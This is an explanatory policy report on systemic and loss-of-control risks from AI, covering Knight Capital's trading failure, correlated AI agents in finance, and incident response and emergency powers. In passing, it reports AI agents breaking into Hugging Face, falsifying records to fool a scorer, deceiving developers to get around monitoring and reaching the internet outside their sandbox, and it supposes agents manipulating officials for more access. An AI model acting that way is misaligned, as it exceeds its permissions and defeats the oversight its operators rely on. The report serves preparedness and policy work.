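Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If staff took three minutes to notice such a fault, five to find the cause and two to shut the router down, the delay would cost about $102 million at that rate. Shutting the router down before looking for the cause would save half of that. An automatic limit that acted within one second would keep the loss to about $170,000. The real loss did not build up this evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. But the example shows why a firm should disconnect a fast system before trying to understand what is wrong with it.

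Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected. At its average pace, the router would have passed that limit in under a second. But Knight had never connected the limit to the router, so the limit could not stop the orders.

Every part of Knight's control loop failed. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code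 there as well. Knight eventually stopped the orders itself, though the SEC does not say how.

### What trading halts can and cannot do

During the 2010 pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not complete any, according to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry. The pause was meant to block a chain of stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. CME Group has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim.

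A halt on one exchange can also shift the problem to another. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several large companies that afternoon, but CME Group notes that orders then went to other trading venues, possibly with fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the futures pause. Some dealers who had to offer a price at all times had entered one-cent bids that they never expected anyone to accept. A halt therefore works best if it covers every venue where people can trade the same asset or close substitutes.

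Price-based halts would have helped Knight less. Its trading contributed to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, so with a halt set at that level, the router could have kept trading the rest. Halts also can't undo completed trades or stop a price from falling on bad news that is true. They give traders time, which helps only if someone uses it to reach a different decision.

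### What general-purpose AI adds

A general-purpose agent might have avoided some of these mistakes. The selling program ignored prices because its instructions left them out. An agent that reads company news would probably question a price of one cent for Accenture. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* accepts that AI could make markets more efficient, but warns that firms using AI may inadvertently act together in ways that make markets less stable.

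Financial firms probably use the same few models. In a survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms have at least two suppliers. But a bank that uses one company's model to answer customers and another's to check contracts can't necessarily replace one with the other on the day it fails. The three largest cloud companies also serve more than 80% of the firms.

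Even a slight similarity between traders matters a great deal. Suppose 100 traders each place a net order that is as likely to be a purchase as a sale, with a typical size (a standard deviation) of $1 million. Some orders cancel out. If the correlation between any two traders' orders is ρ, the typical imbalance left over, in millions of dollars, is

√(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ).

If the traders decide independently, the correlation between their decisions is 0 and the imbalance is $10 million. At a correlation of 0.1 it is $33 million, and at 0.5 it is $71 million. No trader has become larger or more reckless, so a regulator who examined each firm separately would find nothing wrong. But someone has to take the other side of the imbalance, and in 2010 few were willing to do that for long.

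Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if they drift from their original goals, according to Computer Weekly. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. In Anthropic's shared-queue experiment, copies of one model all sent requests constantly, which suggests that agents can crowd one another out even when nobody has told them to compete.

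Shared errors can also do harm without causing a crash. If a widely used model underestimates the risk of lending to a group such as small builders, many banks will lend them too much for years. Trading halts offer no protection against this, because no price moves suddenly.

Agents that act in several markets create more ways for financial stress to spread. In 2010, traders who bought the falling futures were selling shares and index funds at the same time, which carried the fall from one market to the other. An agent that manages a company's cash might hold shares, sell currency and move bank deposits within the same minute. Suppose such agents control 15% of a bank's deposits, and the bank can pay out 10% at short notice. If they all read the same rumour overnight and move the money, the bank runs out of available cash before its managers can respond. Human treasurers might have taken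 two days, long enough for the bank to deny the rumour or borrow from the central bank. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has looked at agents that interact across institutions and sees a risk to liquidity as well as to prices.

These dangers are mostly still ahead. Euronext cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agents, but Breeden said that trading firms mostly gave agents lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. In March the Financial Policy Committee also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The Committee was more concerned by November, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence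 that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to align and control. The report describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability than before.

Regulators may not see a problem building up. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, said in October 2025 that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking the risks of AI. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the FSB found market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce. Regulators would need these two measures most to estimate the imbalance above.

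The Bank of England and its partners are considering a switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Because it would apply across the market, it would avoid the gap between exchanges that hurt Accenture. But an exchange can see orders but not the models that produced them, so it would have to stop everyone or require firms to label their agents' orders. After the pause, if many agents used the same model and saw the same news, they might place the same orders again.

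### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted several services that much of the American economy relies on. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the explanations available two weeks later.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
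| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network, leading to a halt in departures nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

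United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage. In a separate event, a cyberattack breached an unclassified system at the CIA.

A cluster of outages like this can easily happen by chance. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 40% of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions caused by weaknesses in their basic systems. Most of those disruptions were presumably too small to make the news, but after a few large failures were reported, reporters and the public were looking for more.

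AI played an indirect part in at least one outage. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including those at the NSA, did not come back up after this patching. There is no similar evidence for the other outages.

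Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who has also run technology for Chicago and a hedge fund, used to wait before installing a fix so that others would discover any problems first. Suppose a fix has a 2% chance of causing an outage if a company installs it today, and 0.5% if it waits two weeks. If an attack and an outage would do equal harm, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack during those two weeks is below 1.5%, or roughly one in 1,000 a day. The company should therefore wait if attackers need months to exploit a newly published flaw, but install the fix and accept the risk of an outage if they need only a few days. Goldstein thinks companies can no longer wait, since attackers were using the PHP flaws within days.

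The number of fixes has also grown. Microsoft repaired nearly 1,100 flaws in November. If each repair had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a company that needed them all, the chance of at least one such failure that month would be about 10%. AI can therefore make infrastructure less reliable by finding flaws faster than people can carefully repair them, even if no AI system misbehaves. The extra outages may still be worth accepting, because the flaws were there before anyone found them.

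The aviation authority's response worked like a trading halt. Aircraft on the ground can safely wait four hours, so stopping departures was expensive but kept a communications failure from endangering aircraft in the air. A hospital or a power grid can't stop everything while engineers look for a fault, so it needs a way to keep running in the meantime.

### When switching off costs too much

Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent to check for fraud. It also spends $10 million a year on a fallback, which consists of trained staff and an older program that they practise with. The agent then develops a fault that its supplier needs 30 days to repair. With the fallback, the company can switch off the agent within a day, lose $5 million in total and spare its customers nearly all the harm.

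Without the fallback, the company can stop processing payments, at a cost of $5 million a day, or $150 million in all. Or it can keep using the faulty agent, which costs the company $2 million a day, or $60 million in all, and its customers another $6 million a day. The company will probably keep the agent running because that costs it less. The off switch works perfectly with or without a fallback, but the company can afford to use it only if it has kept one.

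Fallbacks tend to disappear gradually because they look wasteful while the main system works. Staff leave or forget what they don't practise, and the old program stops working with newer software. Knight had a similar problem with the code that ruined it, which had been unused for nine years. When staff removed the new code from the servers that were working correctly, they evidently did not realise what the old code would do.

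Shared suppliers make replacement harder still. One bank can switch to another AI company in an emergency, but banks that share a supplier can't all switch on the same day. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of the work and two others handle 20% each. If the largest fails and the other two can each take on a quarter more work than they do now, they can replace only 10 of the missing 60 percentage points. techUK's industry report *Agents of Change* (2026) recommends that financial firms keep mapping their dependencies and planning for substitutes. Those plans need to account for competitors seeking the same substitutes at the same time.

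If an economy ran mostly on AI, many companies would face the same choice as the payments company at the same time, and gradual disempowerment would leave people with less influence over it.

### Whether markets correct the problem

Many economists would reply that companies have strong reasons to prevent such losses, because customers leave unreliable firms, courts make firms pay for the harm they cause, and insurers charge careless clients more. Knight's case partly supports this. Knight itself bore most of the loss, and its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, within a year. The regulator's penalty was small by comparison, at $12 million in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

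But the punishment came after the disaster, and Knight had done little in response to an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that fault but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much.

The payments company shows why good managers might make a similar choice. If a serious fault occurs once in ten years, the fallback saves the company $55 million each time, or $5.5 million a year on average. It costs $10 million a year, so the company is better off dropping it. Customers then lose $180 million per fault, or $18 million a year. Counting the losses it prevents for both the company and its customers, the fallback is worth $23.5 million a year, more than twice its cost. Competition doesn't help much, because in nine years out of ten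 a rival without a fallback can charge less, and customers can't easily tell the difference.

Liability can correct this. If the company had to repay its customers' losses, it would keep the fallback, because it would gain the full $23.5 million a year. But a company can't lose more than it has. If it were worth only $100 million, the fallback would save it at most $95 million per fault, or $9.5 million a year, and dropping it would still be slightly cheaper. Customers would also have to prove that the agent caused their losses, which is harder when several companies' agents were involved in the same payment.

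Compulsory insurance would deal with the limited funds, because the insurer would pay the customers. The insurer could also demand a fallback as a condition of cover. This works well while faults are independent. An insurer with 100 such clients would expect about ten claims a year, or $1.8 billion, and could collect that in premiums. If all 100 clients used the same model and the fault came from the model, the insurer might have no claims for nine years and then $18 billion in the tenth. It would need enough capital to survive that year, and it could set a fair premium only if it knew which clients shared a model, which even regulators find hard to discover.

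## What security institutions can do

Insurers and courts deal with losses after an AI system has caused them, but somebody has to find and stop the system while it is still causing them. Governments would probably turn to their police, armed forces, intelligence services and cyber agencies, which mostly exist to deal with hostile people. An analyst who sees an intrusion asks who did it, what they want and what would deter them. If the source is an AI system at a company in the same country, the intrusion may have happened without anyone wanting it.

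### Agencies built to look for an enemy

In June 2024, the US government held its first exercise on an AI emergency. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), officials and companies met at Microsoft's offices in Virginia to rehearse a cyberattack in which an AI system was the target rather than the attacker.

A month later, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) named loss of control as one of three AI emergencies that the federal government should prepare for. They drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Pandemic planning is probably the closest match, because a virus has no intentions and doctors can isolate patients before anyone knows where the virus came from.

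Hacking laws usually punish people who break into computers on purpose, so they fit badly when an AI agent breaks in against its developer's wishes. The agencies with the most technical skill also tend to have little authority at home, because democracies restrict spying on their own companies and citizens. But a domestic developer is easy to find, has engineers who know the system, and will usually want the incident to end. An agency can call the company directly, provided that the agency knows whom to call and the company knows what it is allowed to share.

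The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 to test whether policymakers understood loss of control, and found a large gap in their knowledge. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington that April. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", said Peter Huang, who took part. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every case.

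The published account doesn't record what the teams decided, so it is weak evidence of how officials would behave. But the scenario does capture a real difficulty. The players had to act before they knew whether they faced an accident at home or an attack. An accident calls for openness with the company and other governments, while a suspected attack calls for secrecy.

Later exercises have used more senior roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council responded to a crisis where AI had taken control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet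 members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Exercises like these can show a minister that nobody in the room has the power to do what everyone has agreed, but they can't show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers write the scenario.

### What the law requires

Four legal measures bear most directly on loss of control in Europe and the United States.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
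|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary code, backed by binding duties in the AI Act | Developers assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", including some losses of control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not enacted | The Department of Energy would evaluate how likely loss of control is |
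| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary, with details unpublished | Developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release |

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody. The agents did falsify records, but their stated aim was to fool a scoring program, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion.

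The reporting deadlines are also long. SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The agents at Hugging Face took an action about every 22 seconds, which amounts to about 3,900 actions in 24 hours and 59,000 in 15 days. A report on the fifteenth day would help officials count incidents and learn from them, but it would come too late to help anyone stop the incident.

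The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, defines loss of control too broadly. As Stix and colleagues quote it, a loss-of-control scenario includes any case where an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction" or "operates beyond the scope intended". Only the last item on the bill's list mentions harm. Read literally, this definition covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. That matters little if the definition only tells a department what to study, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later attached emergency powers to it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

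The June 2026 framework is based on an executive order that explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but the government has gone further in practice. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes tests for loss of control.

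Access before release would also have missed the summer's incidents, which happened during developers' own tests. One of the two OpenAI models at Hugging Face was a research model that the company never intended to release. The AI Act's exclusion of models still in development leaves a similar gap in the EU.

How much these laws reduce the risk remains uncertain, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

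### From the first alarm to recovery

According to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, California, New York and the EU are the three jurisdictions that require companies to report AI incidents. It adds that "reporting is not response", since no federal plan governs what American officials should do next. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in detecting, escalating and containing an incident. In a hypothetical case that illustrates their findings, agents under test at an American AI company get into a port's computers at two o'clock on a Saturday morning and start changing the berth schedule.

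Institutions can respond to a loss of control only after someone notices it. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. There is also no agreement on which warning signs matter most. More than a year later, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection still had not kept pace with AI capabilities. Those affected may notice first, as Hugging Face did in July. At the port, the night shift might notice the altered schedule long before the company realized its agents were missing.

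The port would then report a break-in to the national cyber agency. The company, once it noticed, might have to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither report would mention the other, so officials could spend days looking for a criminal while another office had the explanation. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up protected channels for developers' employees. Both would help, but only if a single office received all the reports and was responsible for comparing them.

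Next, somebody has to decide what to stop. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Thresholds should depend on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose halting the company's tests for a day costs $5 million and prevents $200 million of damage if the agents are the intruders. A halt is then worthwhile once the chance that they are the intruders exceeds 2.5%, so a duty officer could reasonably order it on a strong hint. Cutting off the company's product for all its customers might cost $1 billion a day, which is more than the damage it would prevent even if the officer were certain that the agents were responsible. It therefore makes sense to let a duty officer halt a test but require a minister's approval to withdraw a product.

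*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a similar division, with automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and authorisation by national security officials for escalation. An automatic halt is much better suited to a test, which can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, than to a power grid.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests another way to set a threshold. On the institute's warning scale, the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That is the right question, but it may be the hardest to answer during a night shift, so a duty officer also needs signs she can check, such as whether the agents have reached a second organisation.

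Few governments formally include this kind of emergency in their plans. China does so in its national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives such emergencies legal recognition, but it is little indication of how well anyone would handle one. If the port were in the Netherlands and the company in California, two governments would have to act together. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that international organisations can use their own crisis procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

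Containment depends mostly on the company, because only the company can stop its agents at the source. The port can block their connections and change its passwords. Somani and colleagues call ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone notices. If the agents entered one new network every six hours, a response after one day would involve four organisations, and one after 15 days would involve 60. The company should copy the agents' records before it deletes anything, because investigators will need them.

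The port would still have to recover after the last agent had stopped. If it had 200 servers to check and could rebuild ten a day, recovery would take 20 days, and the harbour master would need people who could bring in ships by radio throughout. Somani and colleagues' recommendations cover this stage in much less detail than the earlier ones. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and so makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy. Gruetzemacher also prioritises resilience for cases where people could never regain control, by restricting in advance what an AI system could attack.

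### Limiting a system before anything goes wrong

An agency can avoid many of these problems by limiting its own AI systems in advance. Nobody can yet say reliably which capabilities or tendencies would lead a model to cause a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues built their preparedness framework around three things that people outside the model can decide: the system's *deployment context* (its purpose and where it works), its *affordances* (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as a network connection), and its *permissions*.

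Take a defence ministry that wants an agent to install software fixes on 5,000 computers in a classified network.

The ministry starts with the deployment context. Military use is high-stakes, so the ministry has to work out how a fault could spread to other systems. If the agent broke the login server, staff might be locked out of everything, including the tools for repairing it. The agent should therefore have no access to the login server, and the repair team needs a way into the systems that doesn't depend on that server.

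The ministry then lists the agent's affordances, with a reason for each. The agent needs an inventory of the computers, a copy of the network for testing, and a tool that installs fixes. It doesn't need internet access, because staff can bring the fixes in. Stix and colleagues also want the ministry to consider every action each affordance could enable. A tool that can install a fix can often install any other program, including on the computers that keep the logs. The ministry could replace it with a narrower tool that accepts only fixes with a valid signature from the supplier.

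Permissions should cover no more than the task requires. If the agent may update 50 computers at a time and must wait an hour between batches, it will need about 100 hours for the whole network. A faulty update that causes trouble within the hour will affect at most 1% of the computers. Batches of 500 would take ten hours but put 10% at risk. The ministry might accept that risk when attackers are already using a flaw, and return to small batches afterwards.

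The institution also has to decide how much a person should approve. In a month with 1,100 fixes, an official who spent five minutes on each would need 92 hours, a little over half her working month. Approving every fix separately on every computer would require up to 5.5 million decisions. She should approve each fix once and let the agent apply it to each computer.

Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate people into giving them more access. An agent might report, perhaps truthfully, that an urgent flaw requires control of the login server. The ministry could require a second official to confirm the flaw from another source before anyone changes the permissions.

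The ministry can use the framework now, without waiting for better alignment research, but the list of affordances may be wrong. In the Claude hacking tests, Anthropic believed that the agents had no internet access when they did. The ministry should therefore have someone try to reach the internet from the agent's computer, rather than trust the diagram. A deeper problem is that nobody can list everything an agent could do with a web browser or a tool that runs any program it writes. Applied strictly, the framework therefore pushes the ministry towards narrower, less useful tools. The framework also does nothing about systems inside AI companies, where the ministry has no say.

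### What officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on national security. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations and collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. The rest were mostly academic and technical experts.

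The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and referrals from other participants, and offered each of them $150. They accept that this probably attracted people who already considered AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. We can therefore use the results as a guide to how an interested group of American specialists thinks, but not to what the average official believes.

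The survey asked for the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of that spread probably comes from the wording, which doesn't specify the number of systems, the duration or the harm. A respondent thinking of a few agents outside human control for a weekend could sensibly answer 90%, while one thinking of a permanent takeover could answer 1%.

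Their other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of something less severe than a disaster. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

According to the survey's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is true only among the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and 16% chose the same range for both. Together they make up 61%, or about 34 people, less than a third of everyone surveyed. Those who chose the same range twice may have put the risk below their limit. Someone who chose "one to five percent" for both might think the risk is 2% and accept up to 4%.

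The answers about institutions are more useful because respondents know institutions from experience. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Among the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its scope in cyberspace, and 48% said regaining control depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. Only 10% of respondents wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies now sell.

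The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* says that the recent incidents happened after its survey closed and would have influenced the results. But the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended two days before the survey closed, although the public learned of it only afterwards.

### Information that companies hold

In the survey's open comments, many respondents worried that the government cannot check what AI companies tell it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that officials must take claims about capabilities "on faith rather than measurement". Cybersecurity Dive treated this as one of the survey's key findings. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that almost all of the foreign policy experts surveyed thought governments were failing to keep pace and AI companies were already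 gaining power relative to the public sector.

An agency can learn about a company's AI system from the company, outside evaluators or employees. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved all three. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

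The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation and the messages. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Companies have legitimate secrets, including customer data and unfixed security weaknesses. But whatever OpenAI intended, employees elsewhere now have a reason to say less when an evaluator asks them questions.

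The law gives such employees limited help. SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues. It apparently does not protect staff who talk to a private evaluator such as METR. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to approved evaluators, with rules about which secrets evaluators may receive and how they must protect them. August (2026) argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that oversight need not depend on the industry's permission. Much oversight currently does depend on it. For example, OpenAI helped set the scope of METR's review of the Hugging Face attack.

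Even an investigator with full access would have too much to read. The OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If the three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had each read one a minute for ten hours a day, they would have covered about 15% in their six days. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 4,000 working years. Investigators therefore have to use AI models, which may make mistakes or have the same faults as the models under investigation. One of the models that METR's reviewers used had taken part in the attack.

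Security institutions can test their tools by planting records of known misconduct among the real ones. If a tool finds 45 of 50 planted records, it probably misses about one in ten records of that kind, though real misconduct may be harder to spot. A second model from another developer would catch some of what the first one missed. People should still read the most important records and a random sample of those the tools cleared. Even if a sample of 300 showed no misconduct, up to about 1% of the cleared records could still show it, or 4.8 million out of 481 million.

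In a small investigation, people can read all the records themselves after a language model has analysed them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to find themes in more than 1,000 open-ended answers to their survey, then read the full text themselves. A security agency could do the same with one night's records from one port.

### Competing risks and emergency powers

Some critics think that work on loss of control takes effort away from dangers with better evidence. In the survey, 72% of respondents placed deliberate misuse of AI among the top three threats to American security, while 39% chose people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology itself wrote in February 2026 that there was hard evidence of AI's potential for misuse, but not yet for loss of control. The summer's incidents have since weakened that statement, but criminals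 and spies are still doing far more damage with AI than runaway agents are. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) rejects the idea of rogue AI but accepts that AI systems pose risks.

The Institute replies that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That argument is weak by itself because it doesn't specify a time period, establish that the probability is anywhere near 5%, or account for how much a given measure would reduce the risk. A government also has many other possible catastrophes to consider.

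Most of the useful measures protect against both cyberattacks and loss of control. Narrow permissions, complete logs, prompt repairs and staff who can work without AI all help against a hacker as well as a faulty agent. Survey respondents also warned that poor cybersecurity would make loss of control more likely. A government with a limited budget should therefore pay for these measures first. Measures that only help with loss of control, such as a duty officer with the power to halt a company's tests and an office that compares reports, are fairly cheap. Plans for fighting an AI system that has spread across the world are harder to justify if they take money from today's cyber defences.

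The danger of secrecy and emergency powers is more serious because it grows as the policy succeeds. An agency that can order an AI company to stop a system can also threaten a company that has annoyed the government. Some newspapers, opposition parties and courts now depend on these systems for their work. Officials could also use an alleged loss of control to demand access to users' conversations. The June framework is already concerning because the government made a company withdraw its models and has kept the scheme's rules secret.

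Secrecy can also make incidents worse. One mistake by the testing company Irregular affected four developers, and as soon as one of them found the fault, the others had reason to check their own records. But publishing exactly how agents broke into a system would help people who want to copy them. An agency could immediately tell affected organisations that an incident had happened and what to look for, and hold back the technical method until they had repaired the weakness.

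Legislators can limit these powers in the same way. An order to halt a test could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the agency could be required to publish its reasons within a few months. Such an order should apply only when a system has acted outside its permissions and could cause serious harm, which would exclude the chatbot with 300 words. These limits would sometimes slow a justified response. But a company that expects fair treatment has more reason to call the agency early, and in most cases so far, officials could not have learned of the problem in time unless the company told them.
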